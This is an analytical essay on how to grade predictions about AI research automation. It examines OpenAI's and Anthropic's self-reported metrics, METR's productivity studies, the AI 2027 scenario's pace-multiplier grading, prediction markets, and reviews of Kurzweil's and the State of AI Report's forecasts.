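These figures measure effort and cost. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI delegates to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. Eight hours spent by an agent on a failed experiment add as much to the total as eight hours spent on a successful one.

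The data on task success come closer to the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

That share leaves out the failures. If agents succeed at 70% of such tasks and need help with 55% of their successes, they complete only about 32% of the tasks without help. The definition also includes tasks that take a few days, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so longer tasks probably require more help.

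This evidence is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows human direction, but it makes the claim a modest one. A system that has completed a few three-day tasks with frequent corrections "can" carry them out in a weak sense. If "can" means that researchers can rely on the system, the published figures aren't enough to settle the question. The sensible grade is "met, according to OpenAI" rather than "met".

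Outside reactions mostly concerned who did the grading and what the news implied. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports the announcement alongside a post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treated new outside findings about Anthropic as consistent with what both companies had been saying. Those findings support the general picture of faster research, but they do not test OpenAI's intern.

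### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human in the loop). At level 3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a brief request while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. No measured area was at level 5.

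Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, reports Claude's monthly share at level 4 from March to August as 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%. Anthropic divided its work into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate each one. Claude's ratings matched those of staff exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two employees who rated the same task gave it the same rating only 35% of the time.

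This is better evidence than OpenAI's announcement in three respects: the scale comes from outside the company, the denominator is explicit, and the index has a value for every month rather than a single verdict. But Claude could agree closely with the staff and still be wrong if the staff overestimate what Claude does. The headline number also depends on the boundary between levels 3 and 4, and people who can't agree on exact levels will often disagree about which side of it a task falls on.

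A forecast about what the index will report for a given month is easy to grade. It is harder to grade a forecast about how much of Anthropic's research is really led by AI, because the index is a self-report in which the company's own product supplies the ratings.

### How well people judge their own speed

METR's 2025 randomised trial is a reason to be careful even with honest self-reports. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers and had them list 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI tools. Random assignment matters because programmers who choose for themselves might use AI mainly on the tasks that suit it.

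Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had no product to promote and had just done the work themselves, yet they were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR started a second round in August 2025 with newer tools, and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now appeared to save 18% of their time, with an interval from a 38% saving to a 9% loss. Newly recruited programmers appeared to save 4%. METR didn't trust these estimates, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI likely helps most with those tasks, so the true savings were probably larger. The first trial is still evidence that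 people misjudge their own speed.

Answers also depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other subgroup, perhaps because they remembered the trial. If so, the answers partly reflect what people have read about AI and productivity.

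### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about AI several times. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, 132 engineers and researchers reported a 50% gain in productivity in August 2025. In February 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document of test results published with the model) included a survey of 16 employees. The median claimed gain was 100%, or a doubling of productivity. With only 16 answers, ranging from 30% to 700%, a few different respondents could have moved the median a long way.

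In a March 2026 poll, 130 Anthropic research staff compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, with what they would have produced without any AI on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about 4x. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate such gains. By October, informal polls on the company's chat system had reached 12x. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as the average answer, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes staff as working "up to" 12 times faster.

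METR has criticised this kind of evidence twice. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report in May, it found the report's survey too small and poorly framed, with questions that were too coarse. According to Infobae, METR described the October polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

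The gap between individuals and the company can be large. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and doesn't help with the other 45%, they finish the whole job only about twice as fast. Anthropic has had this problem, since people there now have more code to review and review has become a bottleneck.

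Anthropic's own claims differ in the same way. Its staff reported 4x in March, but the August Risk Report, as Benzinga describes it, concludes that AI had not yet made the company's research twice as fast. Both can be true if the first is about individuals and the second is about the company. Outsiders have tried to check the individual figure from the amount of code staff produce. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated 2.33 to 2.66, assuming that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It warned that even this may be too high, because AI may write longer code for the same function and staff may produce code that adds nothing to their research.

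A forecast about "uplift", meaning how much faster people work with AI than without it, should specify whose work it covers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one meaning of the 4x claim, which is that Anthropic would value having its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. That is a much stronger claim than a claim that coding is faster, and few respondents to a quick poll probably had it in mind.

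### What makes a statement stronger

A precise statement is easier to prove wrong, so a company risks more by making one. Almost no internal measurement could disprove "pretty much 100%," but "over 80% of the lines merged to production" would be false if the company's database showed 74%, and an employee with access to the database would know. Stating the denominator also lets a grader check whether the number measures what was forecast.

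Formal documents deserve more trust than interviews, mainly because more people review them before publication. Greenblatt believes specific, precise and non-speculative claims in Anthropic's system cards, but puts little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks. He wants Anthropic to publish the AI share of its code in a similar document and explain what that figure counts. But formality helps more with measurements than with judgments. The August Risk Report addressed whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

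Legal liability gives a company a reason to avoid false statements. Under American securities law, investors can sue over materially false statements in the documents a company uses to offer its shares to the public. Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing in November 2026, and a revenue figure in its prospectus would carry a legal risk that a remark on a podcast mostly doesn't. Vague wording weakens this protection, because it is hard to show that a claim about a "large majority" was false.

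A company's announcement is stronger evidence when fear of a lawsuit or an embarrassing correction deters false ones. Suppose a grader sees a 50% chance that a company has reached a milestone, and the company would announce a real success 95% of the time. If it would also announce success in half of the cases where it had failed, the announcement raises the grader's probability only to 66%. If that fear cuts false announcements to 5% of failures, the announcement raises the probability to 95%.

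A company's statement is also more credible when it goes against the company's interest. OpenAI gained little by publishing how often its agents needed help, and Anthropic weakened its own headline claim when it wrote that an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. But a company's interest can depend on the audience. A large speed-up impresses investors, while in a risk report it suggests the company's models may have reached a level its own safety policy treats as dangerous. Anthropic's statement in August that its research was not yet twice as fast would be modest as marketing, but it appeared in a document about risk, where a low figure suited the company.

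### Revenue reports from unnamed sources

Journalists sometimes get figures that a company hasn't published. Their sources may know the accounts, but readers can't tell who the sources are, whether they saw the accounts themselves or what they gain from the story. OpenAI's revenue in 2026 is a useful test, because several figures for it appeared within a year.

OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion. In mid-August 2026, The Business Times reported that annualised revenue had passed $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). On 29 September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that it was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about that figure.

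If revenue doubled from $20 billion to $40 billion between the end of December and the middle of August, it grew by a little under 10% a month. It would then have had to grow by more than 40% a month to reach $70 billion by the end of September. That is possible, since OpenAI began rolling out a new flagship model in early September. The August figure may also have been out of date already, or "over $40 billion" may have meant well over. The two reports may not measure the same thing, either. "Annual recurring revenue" normally counts only subscriptions and other continuing contracts, while a "run rate" may be annualised from sales of every kind.

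The Axios figure only partly meets the standards for company statements. It is fairly precise, but it has no clear denominator, no formal document behind it and no named person who would be held responsible for a mistake. A source who wants a high valuation before a share sale would also have a reason to give a high number. None of this shows that the report is wrong, and newspaper editors can ask a source for documents.

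A grader should consider how close the forecast is to the disputed range. Either 2026 report is enough to confirm a forecast that OpenAI would pass $30 billion by the end of September. Confirming a forecast of $60 billion would depend entirely on the Axios report, so the grader should wait. If OpenAI lists its shares, its prospectus will have to include audited revenue, and anyone can then compare the reported figures with the accounts for the same months.

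A second newspaper helps only if it has a second source. Reports that repeat Axios add no evidence, however many there are.

### Why companies withhold data

Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish what a grader would like to see. Details of which research tasks AI speeds up most could help competitors, and records of individual employees' work could compromise their privacy. OpenAI says that it has to balance transparency against protecting security and proprietary information.

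Anthropic's case is better documented, because METR spent about eleven weeks examining its internal data in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worry METR.

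The argument for secrecy is reasonable for training methods but much weaker for overall figures. Knowing whether Claude wrote 83% or 91% of Anthropic's merged code wouldn't help a rival build a better model. A good reason for secrecy explains why evidence is missing, but it doesn't make the company's claim more likely to be true.

Graders can influence how willing companies are to disclose information. A company that publishes its failures invites criticism that it could avoid by publishing nothing. Greenblatt worries that his post will discourage executives from making specific predictions, and he promises to praise those who make meaningful short-term ones. Graders can similarly encourage disclosure by giving more weight to companies that report unflattering details, such as OpenAI's intervention rate.

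Another weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the company chooses when to publish. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". A company that publishes a measure only in good months will seem to be making steady progress. A regular series with a fixed definition makes this harder, because readers would notice a missing month. Anthropic says it will keep publishing its measurements, and OpenAI has promised to keep reporting its progress. Forecasters could then write questions about each new value before it is published, which nobody could do for the 90% prediction or the research intern.

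## Can predictions about work inside AI companies be graded?

Amodei and OpenAI made predictions that their own companies could measure. Outside forecasters also predict what will happen in these companies, but no company has to tell them whether they were right. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, built a scenario out of such predictions.

### OpenBrain and Agent-1

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes how AI might develop from mid-2025 to the end of the decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Lifland and three others. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that represents whichever American AI company is ahead. In late 2025 OpenBrain's best public model is Agent-0, but the company has also finished training Agent-1, an unreleased model that is especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 OpenBrain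 is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. It releases Agent-1 once competitors have caught up with Agent-0. During 2027 it automates coding and then the rest of AI research, and ends up with AI far better than any human at every intellectual task.

A reader in early 2026 could compare Agent-0 with real products, but the public had no way to find out whether some company had an Agent-1, or whether its research was going 50% faster. The rest of the story depends on these hidden events, because OpenBrain reaches superhuman AI by using its own models to build better ones.

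Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted readers to be able to judge, years later, who had been right. But a scenario is hard to grade because its authors believe some parts more than others. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast episode from August 2026, Lifland explains that the team wrote down what it thought most likely on the big questions, then filled in details it knew were individually unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the story develop, so an error in a detail like that is weak evidence about anyone's judgment.

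The date in the title of *AI 2027* is a similar case. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its members' medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, gives 2030 as Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" when the scenario came out, while the scenario has one in March 2027. If progress is steady, his median implies 34% to 40% of the scenario's pace. If actual progress is faster than that but slower than the scenario, then the scenario was too fast and Lifland's own forecast was too slow.

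### The pace multiplier

The scenario gives one storyline without probabilities, so a grader can't compute a Brier score for it. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026, they asked how fast reality was moving compared with the story. For each prediction with a number, they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, 0.5 that it is moving half as fast, and 2 that it is moving twice as fast. If both start from the same point and reach the same level,

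pace = time the scenario took / time reality took

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, after about six months, so the multiplier (predicted time divided by actual time) is between 0.33 and 0.5, depending on when in June the predicted date falls.

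If progress hasn't reached the predicted level yet, a grader can compare the actual gain with the predicted gain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points out of a predicted 13, or about 19% of the predicted pace if the predicted rise is a straight line.

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that events moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace overall. They grouped the predictions into categories and then combined the categories, getting 58% to 66% depending on the method. Averaging the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They consider these higher figures a worse guide because 7 of the 15 predictions are about compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Compute growth was mostly on pace, but they are much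 less sure how capable a given amount of compute makes an AI, so they prefer to look at capabilities directly.

One set of grades can produce such different totals depending on how they are averaged. In a hypothetical example, suppose the seven compute predictions average 95% and the other eight average 57.5%. The mean of all fifteen is then 75%. If compute is instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four each average 57.5%, the result is 65%.

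The difference matters because Lifland and Kokotajlo use the multiplier to move the scenario's later dates. In the story, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those months by 0.65 moves the leap to between late 2027 and mid-2029, the range Lifland gives before adjusting for slower growth in compute and staff. Dividing by 0.84 would move it to between May 2027 and July 2028, so it would end almost a year earlier. Their reason for weighting by category is good, but a forecaster who publishes the weights with the forecast doesn't have to choose them after seeing the results.

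### From published scores to private judgment

The fifteen grades rest on very different evidence.

| Prediction for 2025 | Forecast | Outcome | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Public scores |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Reported by OpenAI |
| Largest training run | A public model trained with 10^27 operations, and a larger unreleased one | Probably nothing much larger than GPT-4.5 | Outsiders' estimates |
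| Speed-up of AI research | Rising, to reach 1.5 in early 2026 | About the level the forecasters had assumed for early 2025 | The forecasters' own judgment |

Anyone can look up a benchmark score, so mistakes in grading are easy to catch. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) graded the scenario much more favourably than Lifland did, and found that every prediction timed for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. But the survey organisers put the best SWE-bench score of 2025 at 80.9%, so the forecast of 85% was still unmet in December.

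The multiplier is less reliable, even though the evidence for it is public. The 72% starting point appears to be o3's 71.7%, the best-of-five score that the survey organisers rejected. If the true starting point was 65%, the best score rose by 9.5 of the predicted 20 points, which is 48% of the predicted pace rather than 19%. The benchmark's faulty problems may also have put 85% slightly out of reach.

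The grade for the revenue forecast relies on OpenAI's own report, but the forecast of $18 billion would be too high only if OpenAI had overstated its revenue by more than 11%. It is less clear how well revenue measures AI progress. Several readers of the AI Futures Project's August update objected that a company can sell more AI without getting much closer to AI that works without human programmers. One of them thought that much of the industry's 2026 revenue came from trial projects and from deals that suppliers had financed. These objections don't change the revenue grade, but they weaken the case for averaging it into a measure of AI progress.

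### Estimating a secret training run

Companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it by multiplying

number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × training time in seconds

The speed of the chips is public, but their number, their efficiency and the training time usually aren't. Suppose an outsider estimates that 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days. They would have performed about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, roughly a third of the 10^27 used to train Agent-0. But if the true number of chips, efficiency and training time are each 1.5 times the estimate, the total is about 1.2 × 10^27, which is enough to change the verdict.

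An upper limit is easier to work out. In the comments on *AI 2027* (2025) at LessWrong, an online forum, a reader and one of the scenario's authors reasoned from the dates of Nvidia's chip generations. Companies would start training on the Rubin generation in late 2026 at the earliest, and more likely in 2027, so the largest model of late 2026 could have been trained with at most about 10^28 operations. The scenario gives exactly that figure for an early version of Agent-2. A limit like this can show that a forecast was too high, but not that a company came anywhere near the limit.

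Lifland's best guess is that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though he calls the uncertainty extremely wide. He also thinks GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably different continuations of one base model, which would fit with OpenAI not having trained a much bigger one. He notes that outsiders are mostly guessing about this too.

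Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, had the same difficulty. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025) includes the question of whether anyone would release a model trained with 10^27 operations by the end of 2025. In October 2025, traders gave this a 57% chance. As the year ended, the market's creator asked them for evidence on either side. In March 2026, more than two months after the deadline, the question was still open and traders gave it a 28% chance, even though the prediction specified a number and a date.

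### A speed-up that nobody measured

The prediction about "uplift" in AI research is the most central of the four to the scenario, and its grade is the least certain. In *AI 2027*, uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. No company had published a measurement for 2025, so Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the prediction using their own estimate.

They gave it a low grade, mainly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. One of them explained in reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that METR's trial, in which programmers worked more slowly with AI, hadn't come out when they wrote the scenario, so they had assumed too much uplift for early 2025. Their estimate for late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for early 2025.

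Suppose, with invented numbers, that they estimated uplift at 1.3 in April 2025 and predicted it would reach 1.6 by December. They now believe it was 1.05 in April and 1.3 in December. Uplift hasn't risen from the original April estimate, so the pace by that measure is zero. But it has risen by 0.25 from the revised estimate, which is 83% of the predicted 0.30 increase.

The same reply suggests that *AI 2027* "arguably" got an unfairly harsh grade here, but that depends on what the grade is for. The lower starting level matters to someone who wants to know when AI will triple the speed of research, while the revised starting point is the right one for judging how fast uplift is growing. Publishing both multipliers would have served both purposes. The forecasters chose the version that hurt their own score, which makes bias in their favour less likely but doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

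The August update shows how little evidence they had. Kokotajlo put the current uplift for coding at 2. He treated 1.04, a figure from METR's later work, as something like a lower bound. He also considered the average of 4 in Anthropic's staff survey and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Readers can look up the METR and Anthropic figures, but they can't look up the reasoning behind Greenblatt's estimate or reproduce how Kokotajlo weighed the three.

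Another grader would almost certainly find the same SWE-bench score and would probably agree about revenue. They might well disagree about the largest training run. They would have to make their own guess about uplift, and a different result wouldn't show that either grader had made a mistake.

### One graph, two grades

METR's time horizons are public, yet *AI 2027*'s forecast of them has two grades. Lifland and Kokotajlo had shared a graph of how the horizon would grow in their scenario, but the curve they drew contained an error. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of that curve and 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the model they had built in April 2025. A forecast from their newer model would have given a result between the two.

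The choice changes the forecast's assessment from clearly too fast to almost exactly right. If time horizons were one of five equally weighted categories, the choice would also shift the overall grade by almost 8 points, about the width of the published range of 58% to 66%.

The published forecast should be graded at 0.66, because that grade is based on the curve readers saw and could have acted on. The 1.04 figure is useful for judging the underlying model, and Lifland was right to report it. But letting a forecaster replace a published forecast with the one they meant to publish gives them a second chance that other forecasters don't get, even if the error was honest.

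### Grading an unreleased model by the released ones

Lifland and Kokotajlo also went through the scenario's text and found most of its descriptions on pace. The scenario says Agent-1 is great at helping with AI research, and they wrote that AIs were helping a lot with coding but less with other parts of the work. This is a reasonable description of AI in 2025, but it doesn't show whether any company had an unreleased model like Agent-1.

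One reader asked how the predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct. The reader took the original graph to mean that Agent-1 should have an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour. The objection is a good one, because the scenario's description of Agent-1 is loose enough to fit real models, but its time horizon is far longer than theirs. A grade based only on the description misses this gap.

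Other readers found claims that were too vague to grade:

- In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are 3 to 9 months behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the real lead was 0 to 2 months, but didn't say which company held it. A reader asked how they could grade a lead without naming a leader, since different companies were ahead in different areas.
- OpenBrain updates its models "frequently". The same reader had taken this to mean something close to daily retraining and proposed a B or B minus. Kokotajlo answered that such continual learning comes only in early 2027 in the scenario.
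- Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the prediction about help with bioweapons on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their risk levels. A reader pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for its stricter safeguards. A company that raises a risk level as a precaution is admitting that it doesn't know, which is weaker evidence than a test showing that the model is dangerous.

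Some correct descriptions also deserve little credit. For example, the scenario's account of how companies train a model to follow a written list of principles was already true when the scenario came out, as Lifland and Kokotajlo admit.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

Public models are a fair guide to what exists inside AI companies if the companies release their models soon after they start using them. But if they wait half a year, a grader who looks only at public models will be half a year out of date.

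There is very little evidence on the length of this delay. A reader of the February grading took the scenario to mean that a company would have Agent-1 to itself for at least four months, but thought customers were actually getting the best coding agents after only about one month. The reader argued that Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 two months and 12 days after Opus 4.5, and didn't seem to have had the newer model when it released the older one. If so, the delay was shorter than the time between the releases. The reader admitted to speculating. One of the scenario's authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention the point. Another reader disagreed and believed that OpenAI had a much stronger internal model, citing a recent discovery in theoretical physics.

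So the one-month figure is a guess that one forecaster endorsed about one kind of product at the start of 2026. It may not hold for other companies or later models. In August 2026, readers were already asking whether OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased, had changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The answer was no, partly because the forecasts already assume a steady series of stronger models.

Even a small difference in the delay between internal use and public release could affect the grades. The February grading counted models only up to the end of 2025, which excluded Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in early February. If the delay was one month, their developers started using them just after the cutoff, but if it was two months, they were already using them in December. This might change the grade for a prediction about what the best company had internally in 2025,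 though not for one about public models. One of the graders doubted that the newer models would have changed the overall result much.

### The August regrading

The August update raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, with about 75% as the working figure. The forecasters had also changed what they were grading, dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. The higher estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up since February.

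Dropping a low grade raises an average even if nothing in the world has changed. If five categories average 65% and one of them is at 19%, the other four average 76.5%, so removing that category would be enough to explain a rise to about 75%. Removing compute predictions that were on pace would lower the average again. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current speed, but it makes less sense for judging the forecasters, because their early misses are part of their record.

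The forecasters clearly improved their grading by estimating public and internal uplift separately. In February they had used a single number to grade the scenario's predictions about both, in effect assuming that companies had no better AI for their own research than everyone else did.

They declined to grade one prediction, the compute budget of DeepCent (the scenario's name for the leading Chinese company), because they had too little data. Yet they called the scenario's figure for China as a whole, 12% of the world's AI compute, a reasonable estimate, while admitting that they didn't have a great sense of the true number. It is hard to see why they graded the second prediction but not the first.

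The forecasters' biggest miss was about public opinion, where the survey they had chosen showed no rise in concern about AI. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed far more prominent than a year earlier. A reader replied that this impression was biased, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who are interested in it. One of the forecasters agreed that readers with nothing else to go on should trust the survey over his impression. He also thought they perhaps could have left the topic out, because public attention doesn't change how fast AI improves. That is a fair reason to exclude it from an estimate of AI's pace, but it would have been more convincing if given before the prediction failed.

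### The questions Manifold's creator refused

The creator of the Manifold market was stricter from the start and refused questions that were "impossible to resolve accurately", such as whether OpenAI has a secret Agent-1 model helping with its research. The creator also left out questions about capital spending and electricity use, because private companies might not disclose these figures, but offered to add the questions if someone could show how to resolve them.

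The refusal protects traders from losing on an outcome the creator would have to guess. But none of the five remaining questions is about whether AI is speeding up AI research. They cover the leading company's revenue, the mainstream view of AI, whether AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, the 10^27 model, and whether China nationalises its AI research. *AI 2027* could do well on all of them even if no company's research had sped up, and badly on most of them even if Agent-1 existed.

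Some of the remaining questions are also hard to resolve. The creator will decide the computer science question by whether there is an "established consensus" that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. That wording is vague and leaves a lot to one person's judgment, about as much as Lifland and Kokotajlo use for uplift. Although the questions exclude secret events, the 10^27 question still depends on a secret number.

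Lifland and Kokotajlo grade the predictions about work inside AI companies, which keeps the part of the scenario that people most want to know about. But their 65% combines scores based on public evidence with guesses that nobody can check, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell how much of it comes from each. A separate average for the predictions with public evidence would solve most of this problem.

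A third approach is to keep the hidden predictions on the list without forcing a verdict. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by an AI consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the scenario's authors, follows 53 of its predictions. AI agents gather evidence each week, and the consultant manually approves every change of status. In April 2026, 27 predictions were confirmed, ahead or on track, and 4 were behind. Another 13 were "emerging", meaning they lacked explicit evidence for a firmer verdict, and 9 were "not yet testable". The 27 that were confirmed, ahead or on track made up 51% of all 53 predictions, but 87% of the 31 with a firm status. A reader without the full table could easily mistake either figure for the scenario's success rate.

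According to the tracker, the 51% is broadly in line with Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading. This is weak confirmation, because the tracker also uses their grades for calibration. The comparison also mixes two quantities, a share of predictions that are going well and a speed.

One practical advantage of leaving a question open, rather than refusing it, is that evidence about a company's work may come out later. When the Manifold market opened in 2025, its traders could not expect to see how much of any company's research AI was doing. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index has since provided figures going back to February 2026. A grader can't tell from them whether the research was going 50% faster, but one who had kept the Agent-1 question open would now have some evidence about the months in which the scenario has Agent-1 at work.

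## How reliable are published reviews of past predictions?

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave reasons for most of their grades on *AI 2027*, so readers could challenge individual verdicts. Not every review allows this. A grader can use a review as evidence when it points to facts that someone else can check. Without such facts, a verdict is only the reviewer's opinion, and its value depends on how well the reviewer knows the subject and what they stand to gain from the result.

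### One book, several graders

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of them himself. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. In another assessment, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions in the book and rated 102 of them entirely or essentially correct.

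In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) sought an independent grade for Kurzweil's predictions. He started with ten picked at random, then split the book's list into 172 statements and asked for volunteers online. Nine of the eighteen people who signed up did the work, together making 531 assessments on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. Each volunteer got the statements in a different random order, which kept them from choosing the easy ones. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia made 204 assessments and could choose which statements to assess.

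| Grader | Predictions | Correct or mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, shorter list | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, longer list | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong alone | 10 | 50% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% |

The nine volunteers rated 46% of the statements false or weakly false, and the Youtopia group 57%.

Much of the gap comes from how the graders read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. He also gave credit for some predictions that he expected to come true a few years late. Armstrong's instructions, published in the *Assessing Kurzweil* post on methods, allowed two extra years but no benefit of the doubt. A prediction counted only if someone in 1999 could have understood it and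 profited from it.

The score also depends on how a grader splits the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true. The passage scores 50% if it counts as two predictions, or zero if it counts as one that had to come true as a whole.

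The nine volunteers' result is probably the best of the five, because they had no stake in Kurzweil's reputation and Armstrong published their anonymised answers. But as a commenter pointed out, the volunteers may not have known about some recent products, and Armstrong didn't show them Kurzweil's evidence to see whether they would change their minds. Kurzweil's essay is useful even to a reader who rejects his verdicts, because it names the products he relied on, such as a Spanish–English voice translator that came out for the iPhone in October 2009, and anyone can check whether they existed.

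Kurzweil had answered earlier critics in 2010, accusing them of selection bias. His example was a commentator who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored almost all the rest. That objection doesn't apply to Armstrong, whose volunteers graded the whole list. Kurzweil doesn't seem to have replied to Armstrong directly, and four years after Armstrong's assessment he still told Fortune (2017) that 86% of the predictions were correct.

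The blogger Dan Luu got a far lower figure, 7%, when he graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited in support of the 86%. He graded a different selection of predictions than the volunteers did, so his 7% doesn't contradict their 42%. But the range from 7% to 94% is a good reason to ignore any accuracy rate published without the list of predictions it covers.

### The State of AI scorecard

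The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. It promises never to edit the original wording, never to revise a verdict quietly, and to publish a one-line justification for each grade. It also advises readers to treat partial grades with suspicion, since the people who made the predictions also grade them.

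By the 2026 edition they had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate depends on what happens to the partials:

- 33/69 = 48% if only full hits count
- (33 + 6.5)/69 = 57% if a partial counts as half a hit
- 33/56 = 59% if the partials are dropped

The way a review counts partials matters more in a year with many of them. The predictions from 2025 produced 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses, so the success rate for that year is 20% if partials count as misses, 45% if each counts as half a hit, and 40% if the review excludes them.

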